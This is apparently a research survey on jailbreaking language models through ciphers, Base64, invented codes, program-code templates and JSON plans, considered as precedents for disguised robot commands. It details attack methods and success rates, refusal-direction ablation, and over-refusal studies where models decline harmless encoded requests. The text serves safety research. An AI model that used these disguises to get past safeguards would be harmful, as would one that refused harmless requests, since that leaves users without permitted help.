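# Code, cipher and structured-format jailbreaks of text models as precedents for disguised robot tasks

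## Refusal training and how language models control robots

Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use refusal training to teach them to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway. Many jailbreaks use persuasion or role-play. Others make the same request but change the format of the request or the model's answer, for example from plain prose to a cipher, program code, a structured notation such as JSON, or a list of coordinates.

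Structured formats that would be unusual in conversation are normal in robotics. A motor cannot execute a sentence, so when a language model controls an arm or a robot dog, its output has to reach the machine as function calls, labelled fields or numbers. Researchers have jailbroken such robots too. How well the older attacks on text models predict attacks on robots depends on what refusal training teaches and on which part of a robot's control system could refuse.

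### How a model learns to refuse

In its simplest form, refusal training teaches a model to imitate example answers. Developers pair harmful requests with short refusals, mix these pairs into a larger set of ordinary requests with helpful answers, and fine-tune the model on the mixture, which means continuing its training so that the answers in the data become more probable. For a request x and a target answer y, the training minimises −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where π is the probability the model gives to each next token (a word or a piece of one). The formula has no term for harm, so the model learns from the examples which inputs to answer with a refusal such as "I'm sorry".

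A model can learn to refuse from little data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which making refusals about 5% of the training pairs was often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) gives a complete research-scale recipe with 80 harmful requests, answered by eight stock refusals in rotation, and 80 harmless requests with normal answers. Its data contain no tool calls, which are commands a model sends to other software.

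*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the refusal training behind OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. Fine-tuning first teaches the model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. Reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts, then rewards it for refusing when it should. The model bases its decision on the intent that the prompt suggests, so small changes in wording can change the result. The OpenAI team gave o3 two prompts asking for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. It answered in full when the prompt read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious.

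For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training reward to the helpfulness of the answer multiplied by its safety, each scored from 0 to 1. A clearly unsafe answer therefore gets no reward, however innocent the prompt looked. This should help against disguised requests if the grader can recognise an unsafe answer. That is a reasonable assumption for written instructions but a doubtful one for a list of coordinates.

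There is also evidence that models learn the surface features of harmful requests along with the substance. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that training on refusal statements makes models rely on superficial cues, the kind that make a question about where to "shoot a good photo" look dangerous. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace over-refusal, in which models decline harmless requests, to innocent phrases that happened to appear in harmful training examples. A disguise exploits the same weakness by removing the cues and keeping the meaning. If the model can still read the disguised request, its abilities cover a case that its refusal training does not, a failure known as mismatched generalization.

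Refusal also corresponds to a fairly simple pattern inside the model, called the refusal direction. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, which successive layers update. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 open chat models, averaged the activations of each group at the tokens just after the instruction, and subtracted one mean from the other: r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless). This gave one candidate vector for every layer and token position, and they kept the one that worked best on separate validation prompts. Adding r to the activations at its layer made the models refuse harmless requests; one declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous". Removing it at every layer, by replacing each activation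 x with x − (x·r̂)r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length one, made them answer harmful requests. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal and found them clearly distinct, yet shifting activations along any of them raised refusals and over-refusals in much the same way. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports a direction that carries over from one human language to another. That result doesn't establish whether the direction also carries over to ciphers or coordinates, but researchers can measure this.

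### Counting successful attacks

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce the harmful output or action. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the RoboPAIR attack, uses this per-attempt rate. Many text studies instead count a request as broken if any one of K tries works, which can make the rate much higher. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the same logic to defense, so a model facing an attacker with n attempts passes only if it withstands all n.

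An attack's success rate also depends on how success is defined. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models and judged the replies in three ways. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded in 96.0% of cases when success meant only that the reply contained no stock refusal phrase, but in 2.7% when a second model had to rate the reply specific and convincing. When the team reviewed 50 replies from one of the three models, 31 had only translated the request back into English. When a model misunderstands a disguised request, its reply contains no refusal phrase, so a keyword count records it as compliance. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) adds that a judge can err at different rates on different systems, which skews a comparison even when the definitions of success agree.

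A success rate from a robot study may measure harmful text or harmful movement. Robey and colleagues counted an attack on a self-driving model as successful if it produced a driving plan that would cause harm if a vehicle followed it, but they required a robot dog to physically perform the action. The age of the model also matters. Two of their three robots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as significantly harder to jailbreak than even its immediate predecessor, and now tests the safety of the model's actions as well as its final reply.

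### Code, JSON plans and direct movement

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical system into a planner (the language model that turns a user's instruction into commands), a translation module (which puts those commands into a form the hardware accepts) and the hardware. The action interface is the set of outputs that another system will carry out. A primitive is one basic command in that set, such as closing a gripper or walking a set distance.

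One option is to have the planner write a program. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave a code-writing model a few worked examples followed by each instruction as a comment, and the model continued with Python that called the robot's primitives. Before running the program, the system checked it for import statements, certain special variables and two functions that execute arbitrary code. These are all dangers to the computer, and the system did not check where the arm would go. The model could refuse by calling the primitive `say(text)` to have the robot speak the refusal, but it could just as easily call the movement afterwards.

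*ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) states the task as the name of a function. The prompt imports the available actions, lists the objects in the room, shows some finished examples and ends with a name such as `microwave_salmon`, and the model then writes the function's body. In a simulated household, GPT-3 completed 34% of tasks this way and none when the prompt described the same things in prose, so there were good engineering reasons to use code instead. But the eleven available actions, such as `grab`, `walk` and `open`, include no way to speak. A refusal would have to be an empty function body or a comment, which the interpreter skips. The interpreter would reject an ordinary "I can't help with that" as a syntax error, and the robot would not move.

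A plan written in JSON, a notation of labelled fields that most software can read, can keep a robot's speech separate from its actions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built their test system this way in *BadRobot*, a study of attacks on robot arms. A speech module reads the `response` field aloud, while the arm's controller receives the `function` field, a list of actions from a fixed pool. A complete refusal has an apology in `response` and an empty list in `function`. But an apology beside a full list of actions is also valid JSON, and the arm follows the list. A model might also abandon the format and refuse in prose, leaving the controller with no actions to run.

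Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements without a written plan. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), reports that most of them learn by imitating demonstrations, usually starting from a model already trained on web text and images. Some, such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, represent movements as discrete tokens and generate them the way a chatbot generates words. Others predict continuous numbers directly, or use flow matching, which learns to turn random noise into a suitable action.

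Such a model may have no sentence in which to refuse, and its training includes little practice in doing nothing. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that each demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is done, and that some data pipelines delete the moments when the robot stands still. They gave six trained versions of such models an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen. The arm moved in every episode, and five of the six models completed a task nobody had asked for in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. Adding a sentence before the instruction to tell the robot not to move without a task stopped none of them. The tests used missing instructions rather than harmful ones, but they are relevant to refusal because a model that never holds still has no way to decline.

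When a model controls a robot, refusal has to be a kind of movement command. *HazardArena* (2026) uses an outside wrapper that replaces the model's action with a zero-motion command, mainly before the robot commits to the hazardous step, because a later interruption can be physically unstable. *RationalVLA* (2025) describes two other options, either fine-tuning the model to output no action when an instruction is defective or placing a second model above it to reject such instructions. How to stop safely also depends on what the robot is already doing. In the opening example of *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026), the robot already has a wine bottle in its gripper, and the safe way to abandon the task is to keep holding it.

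### One request in five formats

To compare the designs, suppose someone wants a robot arm to push a neighbour's vase off a shelf. The model declines when asked in plain words, because this would damage another person's property. The same request can reach the model in at least five forms.

| Version | What the model receives | What this still shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sentence | "Push my neighbour's vase off the shelf." | The act, the object and the owner |
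| Letter-shift cipher | The same sentence with every letter moved three places along, so that "vase" reads "ydvh" | Everything, if the model can decode it, but no familiar words |
| Unfinished function | The name `push_neighbours_vase_off_shelf()` above an empty body | Everything, as a label on a programming task |
| JSON plan | The request, with an instruction to fill in a spoken reply and a list of actions | Everything, in plain words, along with a field waiting for actions |
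| Bare arm movements | Raise the gripper to a given height, move it to a given point, sweep it 30 cm to the left | Positions and distances; no vase, no neighbour, no fall |

The cipher, the function and the JSON plan all preserve the request's meaning, so a patient reader could work it out, and presumably a capable model could too. The bare movements omit that meaning. The same sweep of the arm is harmless over an empty shelf, just as Huang and colleagues observe that "move forward" is safe in open space and catastrophic near a cliff. A camera would help somewhat by showing the model the vase, but the picture would probably not show who owns it or whether the owner wants it gone.

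The movements can also arise in two easily confused ways. A user may dictate them without mentioning a vase, or may give the instruction in a plain sentence that the system turns into movements. Liang and colleagues show how much information this translation removes: "move the coke can a bit to the right" becomes a change of 0.1 in one coordinate between closing the gripper and opening it. A model that follows dictated movements may lack the facts about the task, whereas one that translates the plain sentence has those facts and complies anyway, which is much closer to what happens with a cipher or an unfinished function.

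Failures found with the cipher, the function and the JSON plan may not predict what happens with the bare movements. If refusal training takes hold mainly in prose and weakens as the format moves away from it, the failures should be worse with coordinates, which are further from prose than the other formats. But the tests may not measure the same thing. In the three middle versions, the model can tell what is being asked and the test is whether it still refuses, whereas with dictated movements there may be nothing in the request to refuse.

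## Ciphers, encodings and the limits of refusal training

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described two ways refusal training can fail, and most later work on encoded requests starts from their explanation. They designed attacks around each kind of failure and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Their main test set was 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, so the developers had already worked on getting their models to refuse them. They labelled every reply by hand as harmful, refused or unclear, so a misread cipher did not count as compliance.

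Competing objectives arise because a chatbot learns to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse. An attacker can write a prompt that makes refusal conflict with the other two objectives. One attack told the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model tends to follow this harmless instruction, and a refusal is then an unlikely continuation. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of the requests with this prompt, but to only 6% when the required opening was "Hello!". Another attack forbade the usual wording of refusals and worked on 25% of the requests. When the rules were reversed to invite an apology, the prompt never worked.

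Mismatched generalization arises because refusal training uses far less data than a model's initial training. The initial data covers an enormous range of text, including program code, encodings and many languages, while most refusal examples are in ordinary prose. A model can therefore understand a request that looks nothing like the ones it learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues' 2023 list of possible cases includes ciphers, Morse code, translation and answers in "unusual output formats" such as JSON, which many robot planners use to write their plans.

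### The Base64 experiment

Base64 is a standard encoding that writes any data with 64 ordinary characters, so that "vase" becomes "dmFzZQ==". Software can easily decode it, but the encoded text contains no familiar words. Wei and colleagues encoded the request, the answer or both, and counted how often each model produced a harmful answer.

| Request | Answer | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
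|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Base64 | Plain | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain | Base64 | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| Base64 | Base64 | 34% | 38% | 3% |

The paper concludes that encoding the request matters more than encoding the answer, but the difference is small in a test of 32 requests. Encoding only the request produced three harmful answers from GPT-4 and none from Claude v1.3, while encoding only the answer produced two from GPT-4 and one from Claude. Encoding both had a much larger effect, producing 11 harmful answers from GPT-4 and 12 from Claude.

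Encoding the request was not enough on its own, so the unfamiliar input can't be the whole explanation. The paper suggests that what a model has already written steers what it writes next, which is the same property that the cheerful opening exploits. A model that has begun to answer in Base64 would then be less likely to switch to a refusal such as "I'm sorry". The Base64 attack is the standard example of mismatched generalization, but it seems to involve some competing objectives too. This matters for robots because a planner usually has to answer in code or JSON, whatever the user's request looks like.

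GPT-3.5 Turbo's figures were low for a different reason: it was safe because it could not read the messages. When the request and the reply were both in Base64, 91% of its replies were unclear, and it could not answer a harmless request in Base64 either. GPT-4 had similar trouble with ROT13, a cipher that shifts every letter thirteen places, with 62% of its replies unclear.

Wei and colleagues took this as evidence that larger models would not fix the problem. Scale did help against some attacks. The best role-play prompt worked on 97% of the requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4. Claude v1.3 refused them all, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role-play, but that training did nothing about Base64. Each new code a model learns is another format that refusal training may not cover. Wei and colleagues therefore called for "safety-capability parity", meaning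 that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that can't decode Base64, for instance, can't flag a harmful request written in it.

GPT-4 and Claude are closed models, so nobody outside the companies could check what their refusal training contained. The paper describes its explanation of the Base64 result as likely rather than proven.

### Reading is a condition for the attack

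If this explanation is right, cipher attacks should succeed more often as models get better at reading ciphers, for as long as refusal training lags behind, and others could test this. The attack success rate is R × C, where R is the chance that the model reads the cipher well enough to answer and C is the chance that it complies once it has read the request. The attack fails if the model cannot read the cipher, but a model that can read it is at risk unless its refusal training also covers requests in that cipher.

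The first factor, R, gives a robot no protection. A planner has to read and write its robot's commands to be useful, so R is already close to one for the action interface, and protection depends entirely on C.

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest early test in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, using a method they named CipherChat. The prompt told the model to act as a cipher expert, explained the cipher and gave three enciphered examples of harmful requests with harmful answers. A program decoded the replies, and GPT-4 judged which were unsafe. The test covered 11 areas of harm, with 199 requests in each. The most effective cipher for English was ASCII, which replaces each character with its numeric computer code. It drew unsafe answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo 23.7% of the time and from GPT-4 72.1% of the time.

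The explanation predicts this pattern, and the results for requests about crime let us separate the two factors. For that category, people checked whether 50 replies per cipher were natural and relevant, which gives a rough value for R. The Caesar cipher here is the letter shift from the vase example.

| Model and cipher | Natural, relevant replies | Unsafe replies | Unsafe replies after harmless examples |
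|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, ASCII | 48% | 37.2% | 22.6% |
| GPT-4, ASCII | 100% | 68.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4, Caesar | 94% | 73.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4, Morse | 86% | 55.3% | 39.7% |

Dividing the unsafe replies by the relevant ones gives an estimate of C. For ASCII it is about 78% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 68% for GPT-4, so the stronger model was no more willing to comply with what it understood, though it understood more. The estimate is crude because the judge looked at all replies and the human check covered only 50. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not hold a conversation in Caesar or Morse. Neither model could use a random alphabet the team made up, even after more than ten examples.

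When Yuan and colleagues replaced the harmful examples in the prompt with harmless ones (last column of the table), GPT-4's rate of unsafe replies in ASCII fell from 68.3% to 2.0%, below GPT-3.5 Turbo's. In Caesar and Morse, a quarter to two fifths of GPT-4's replies were still unsafe. The high rate in ASCII therefore depended more on the harmful examples than on the cipher, but it required both, since the same examples in plain English produced only 1.0% unsafe replies from GPT-4.

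Anthropic's Claude 2 is another exception. Its replies in ASCII were relevant 96% of the time and never unsafe, which shows that being able to read a cipher does not by itself make a model vulnerable. Its refusal training may have extended to ASCII, but the experiment can't confirm this.

Yuan and colleagues also tested a prompt that contained no cipher. They told GPT-4 that it was an expert in an unspecified "Cipher Code", but used ordinary English for the harmful examples, the request and the expected answer. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 70.9% of the crime requests. The figure was 1.0% when the examples were harmless, and also when "English" replaced "Cipher Code" in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues speculate that models have a secret cipher of their own. A simpler possible explanation is competing objectives: the role and the examples together made a harmful answer the natural way to continue.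 Refusal training had covered plain English, so a gap in its coverage of ciphers can't explain this result. When a jailbreak combines an unusual format with role-play or examples, the format may therefore not be the reason it works.

### Codes tuned to the model

A year later, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) showed in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* that invented codes could work. They generated random one-to-one replacements for the letters of the alphabet, taught them to the model through translation examples in the conversation, and sent the harmful request in the new code. They could give stronger models harder codes by changing how many letters were replaced and whether the replacements were other letters or numbers.

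On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the attack succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 86.3% of 320 requests, counting a success if any of 20 codes worked. Repeated tries more than doubled the single-attempt rate on every model, so a single code must have succeeded less than about 43% of the time. Human reviewers excluded any answer that was not practical, specific and correct. For comparison, 11 older encodings, including Base64, Morse and the Caesar cipher, succeeded on 20.9% of the requests, again counting a success if any of them worked.

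The effect of difficulty was clearest on two smaller models, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The attack worked best on them with codes of intermediate difficulty. They decoded and refused requests written in an easy code, and produced gibberish when the code was very hard.

Huang and colleagues offer a different explanation for this, which they call computational overload. A model under this attack has to decode the request, work out an answer, encode it and judge whether the request is harmful, all at once. If the translation takes up too much of its limited capacity, the model does the other tasks worse, including judging harm. In support, they show that scores on a general multiple-choice test fall steadily as the code gets harder. They distinguish this from mismatched generalization because the failure would come from the effort of processing the code, not from the code's absence from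 the refusal data.

Two explanations fit the peak at middling difficulty. As a code gets harder, R falls because the model reads it less well. C rises, but it may rise because the text looks less like the refusal examples or because the model has less capacity left to judge it. The product of R and C has a peak in both cases. Google's Gemini models fit neither explanation neatly, because they had no peak and easier codes kept working better on them.

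In the same study, Huang and colleagues tested the demand for parity by having a second model check Claude 3.5 Sonnet's inputs and outputs for harm. When the checker was another copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and so as capable as the model it guarded, the attack success rate fell by only 10 percentage points from 73.8%. A weaker checker, Claude 3 Haiku, stopped nearly every attack but also blocked 96% of harmless requests written in the same code. A checker probably needs to be able to read the code, but that evidently isn't enough.

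### Unfamiliarity or overload

Mismatched generalization and overload imply different behavior once a model becomes fluent in a code. If overload causes the failure, a fluent model has capacity to spare and should start refusing again. If mismatched generalization is the cause, the model should keep complying despite its fluency until its developers train it on refusals in that code. The cleanest test would vary fluency and refusal training separately, but the published evidence covers only parts of that experiment.

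Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured how much ability Claude models lose under 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its score on biology and other science questions, while Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to the maximum, lost 7.7%. Much of the difference arose because the stronger models could decode ciphers that Haiku could not. A given code therefore burdens models less as they improve. If cipher jailbreaks worked mainly by overloading the model, an old code should become less dangerous for each new model and attackers would need harder ones, as Huang and colleagues expect. But Zhu and colleagues scored answers to benchmark questions and did not measure whether the models refused harmful requests, so their results cannot settle whether this happens. They also found that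 scores fell nearly twice as much on questions requiring long reasoning as on questions of recall. That fits the idea of a shared capacity, although they did not test the mechanism.

Another approach keeps the language plain and adds a different kind of burden. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tried something close to this with OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b. One role-play format drew harmful answers in one of seven harm categories. When the prompt also asked the model to rate its confidence, the count rose to five. They attribute the increase to overload. The result is weak support for that explanation, because seven categories are very few and the extra demand may have made the prompt look more like legitimate work.

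Researchers can also look for evidence inside the model. Overload is the likelier explanation if a struggling model's activations carry no sign that an encoded request is harmful, and mismatched generalization is likelier if the sign is there but the model still doesn't refuse. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect harmful exchanges, then applied them to models fine-tuned to use new letter-level ciphers. The probes had never seen the ciphers, but they ranked harmful exchanges above harmless ones with up to 98.85% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Information about harm survived the encoding in these models, which favours mismatched generalization. But fine-tuning had made the models fluent, so the result is weak evidence about a model still struggling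 with a code introduced a few lines earlier.

The simplest missing evidence is how a model responds to a harmless request in the same code. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests on similar topics to four open models, first in plain text and then with the letters swapped for look-alike characters from other alphabets.

| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Look-alike, harmful | Look-alike, harmless |
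|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

The figures are refusal rates. Llama refused harmful and harmless requests equally often, so its refusals gave no information about whether a request was harmful. A test using only encoded harmful requests would miss this and make all four models look safe. Most of Llama's over-refusal came from the wording around the request. When the team kept the text plain but left in the instructions announcing an encoding, Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests. Qwen's over-refusal came from the changed characters, and the surrounding instructions made almost no difference.

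Neither explanation in its simple form accounts for a model that learns to treat the disguise itself as a reason to refuse. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to know the cause, and a second encoding gave different results on the same models. But they found that, over Tülu's published training stages, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests widened by 25 percentage points in plain text and by 26 with look-alike characters. Refusal training evidently does carry over to some disguised text, although the gap started smaller there and, in this case, never reached its plain-text size.

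Unfamiliarity generally explains why a model complies with a request in a code it reads easily, as GPT-4 does with the Caesar cipher. Overload is a more plausible explanation when the code is close to the limit of what the model can handle. A request for a robot arm to clear the neighbour's vase off a shelf, written as ordinary function calls, belongs to the first case because the planner routinely writes such calls.

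### What human languages add

Human languages allow a similar comparison without first teaching the model a cipher or showing it harmful examples. A model may already understand a language that rarely appears in its refusal training. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* includes results for 572 harmful requests translated into 13 languages besides English. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of them in English and 82.9% in Yoruba, a West African language. The figures were 9.6% and 74.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.4% and 56.6% for Google's Gemma-2-9B. All three models complied at similar rates in German and English.

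The study counted replies that did not refuse, without checking whether the answers were useful. Nguyen and colleagues found that translated attacks often produce only a translation, and this is probably true of many of the Yoruba replies as well.

The models' refusal directions computed from different languages were nearly parallel. Removing the direction found in German, Chinese or Thai made the models comply with harmful requests in almost every language. Adding the English direction cut Gemma's compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28%. So the refusal direction also works in Yoruba, and the failure seems to come earlier, when the model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The activations for the two kinds of request form clearly separate clusters in English but lie closer together in other languages, where the harmful requests that got through fell between the clusters.

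This helps to reconcile the two explanations of cipher attacks. Harmful requests can be harder for the model to classify simply because the language is unfamiliar, even when no decoding task uses up its capacity. However, the measure of separation does not reliably predict behaviour. Llama scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German, but it almost always refused in German and seldom in Yoruba. The authors think the Yoruba score is misleadingly high because the harmful requests form a tight cluster that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones.

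Some models are about as safe in other languages as in English. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested six models on 200 HarmBench requests in ten languages. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 6% of the requests in English and 54% in Bengali. GPT-4o's rate stayed between 3% and 8% in every language, and Claude Sonnet 4's between 1.5% and 6%, with English among its highest. Only the companies know whether broader refusal training or better command of the languages made the difference.

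Safe behaviour on plain requests was a poor predictor of behaviour under attack. With a prompt that forbade the usual refusal phrases, GPT-4o's unsafe answers rose to 15% in English and 82% in Bengali. Under the same attack, Claude Sonnet 4 gave no unsafe answers in English but complied with 47.5% of the requests in Swahili. The gap between languages already existed, but it only showed when the prompt created competing objectives.

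Atil and colleagues also rewrote each request as a formula of symbolic logic, with a cover story about formal semantics. The English words remained readable inside the formula. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers rose from 4% to 61%, while Claude Sonnet 4's stayed at 6%. A disguise can therefore work without hiding any words, although here too the cover story may have caused part of the increase.

### Old ciphers and newer models

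The fixed ciphers of 2023 have become much less effective. In the 2024 bijection study, none of the 11 older encodings got Claude 3 Opus or Claude 3.5 Sonnet to comply with any of 50 requests from another test set. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that Base64 had limited effect on two mid-sized open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, and that about a fifth of the answers passed a low threshold for harm.

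Refusal training does not explain all of the failed attacks, however. None of the models in that study could decode ROT13, and Llama-3.1-8B could not decode Base64 either. In the earlier formula, a low attack success rate can result from a low C or a low R. Only a low C is likely to last, because the next version of the model may be able to read the cipher.

Some recent commercial models can still be jailbroken with codes taught in the prompt. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 4 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash each gave harmful answers through made-up ciphers in all five attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five attempts but supplied little detail. GPT-5.5 did so in one of five, and in all five when a second, well-known jailbreak was added. Older and smaller models such as GPT-4.1 and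 Claude Haiku 4.5 produced gibberish.

Wei and colleagues anticipated this pattern, in which a new ability brings a new weakness. The evidence is thin, though, because five successes in five attempts would still happen about one time in twenty if the true success rate were only 55%. Huang and colleagues had also taught models random codes in the prompt two years before Rivasseau presented the attack as new. They jailbroke GPT-4o, an older model than GPT-4.1, by choosing easier codes, so whether a model is "too weak" for such an attack depends on how hard the code is.

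The attack also worked only when the models answered without reasoning in writing first. With reasoning switched on, they translated the request back into plain English, and their refusal training worked again. Both explanations fit this result, because writing the request out in English makes it familiar and also lets the model think more before it answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, does not let users switch reasoning off, and Rivasseau expects the attack to mostly fail on it and later Claude models. These results all concern written answers, and Rivasseau did not test whether the same ciphers could make an AI agent carry out a harmful tool call.

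## Harmful requests written as program code

Unlike a cipher, a code disguise usually leaves the words of a request readable. It changes the apparent task, so that the model seems to be finishing a program instead of answering a question. The unfinished vase function is a simple case, and an attacker might place it in a half-written class with a comment explaining what it does. Because the model can read the request directly, R in the earlier formula is close to one, and the attack depends almost entirely on C, the chance that a model complies with a request it has understood.

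Some robot planners, such as ProgPrompt's, normally receive their instructions in a similar code format. If code by itself weakened refusal, such a planner would be more likely to accept harmful requests even from users who weren't trying to disguise them. It therefore matters how much of these attacks' success comes from the code rather than the rest of the prompt.

### Two attacks from 2024

*CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used a fixed template that stores the request in a data structure. The model has to write a function that reads the request back out, then fill an empty list with the steps of the task. In the template's three versions, a string keeps the sentence whole, a queue holds its words one by one, and a stack holds them in reverse, so the vase request would start with "shelf" and end with "push". The team tried each version once on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench,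 a standard test set, with eight models.

On average, the string succeeded on 51% of requests, the queue on 68% and the stack on 78%. The headline figure of about 80% or more on every model is based on the version that worked best on each. The strongest models mostly resisted readable code. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 complied with 12% of the requests as strings and 81% as stacks, while Claude 2 complied with 24% and 84%. Most of the success against these two models thus came from scrambling the word order, which is closer to a cipher. Some weaker models tended to mistake the first word in the stack for the whole task. Llama-2-7B's rate fell from 88% with the queue to 54% with the stack because the model misread more of the requests.

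Ren and colleagues suspect that training on code gives models a bias towards completing programs, and that this bias outweighs safety. To test this, they put an ordinary sorting program in front of the prompt. On 50 requests stored as queues, the attack's success rate rose from 32% to 42% for GPT-4 and from 36% to 54% for Claude 2. When the request was in plain prose, the program had no effect and the rate stayed at 0% for both models. Adding code evidently weakens refusal only when the request itself is part of the program.

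*CodeChameleon* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combined the two kinds of disguise more openly. It rearranged the words of each request, for example by length or by odd and even position, and included a Python function for restoring the order. The model could not run the function but could work out what it did. The rest of the prompt was a class with methods for decoding, planning and solving the problem, plus instructions not to refuse. On a set of 820 harmful requests, the attack succeeded 77.5% of the time on average across seven models, and 86.6% of the time on GPT-4.

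Lv and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 help separate the effects of scrambling the request and writing the instructions around it as code. Scrambling raised the success rate by 24 percentage points when the instructions were in prose and by 63 points when they were in code, so each disguise made the other more effective. Lv and colleagues then left the request unscrambled and forced the model's reply to begin with words of agreement, which is possible with an open model. Llama 2 gave harmful answers 88% to 99% of the time, so the scrambling was unnecessary. This is a very direct form of the competing-objectives attack.

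### CodeMimicry

*CodeMimicry* (Liang, Huang and Chen, September 2026) replaced the fixed template with a second language model that writes a new program for each request. (This is not the Liang who led *Code as Policies*.) The attacking model, DeepSeek-R1, writes a class with an unfinished main method. Its comments describe the harmful content as something respectable, such as a simulation, and it adds helper functions and parameters to make the class look like real work. A fixed wrapper then instructs the target model to complete the code with detailed printed steps, avoid several words common in refusals and begin its answer in a set way.

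GPT-5-chat scores each answer for harm from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as a success. After a failure, the attacking model receives the answer and its score and rewrites the program, up to a total of five tries. On 50 AdvBench requests, the attack had an average success rate of 96.25% across eight models and needed an average of 1.51 tries. On 70 HarmBench requests, the average success rate was 96.07%.

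The table compares the AdvBench results with those of older attacks, which the team ran on the same requests. *EquaCode* (Liang, Huang and Chen, 2025), an earlier attack that shares two authors with this one, writes the request as an equation in which the steps are the unknown and asks for a program to solve it. PAIR, which RoboPAIR adapts for robots, also has an attacking model revise its prompts, but in prose.

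| Target model | CipherChat | CodeAttack | EquaCode | CodeChameleon | PAIR (prose) | CodeMimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6% | 36% | 82% | 94% | 32% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 34% | 100% | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| GPT-5 chat | 22% | 6% | 84% | 94% | 18% | 96% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 20% | 84% | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 4% | 24% | 70% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 20% | 94% | 98% | 72% | 100% |
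| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 62% | 70% | 48% | 40% | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 44% | 88% | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| Average | 15% | 28% | 78% | 85% | 34% | 96% |

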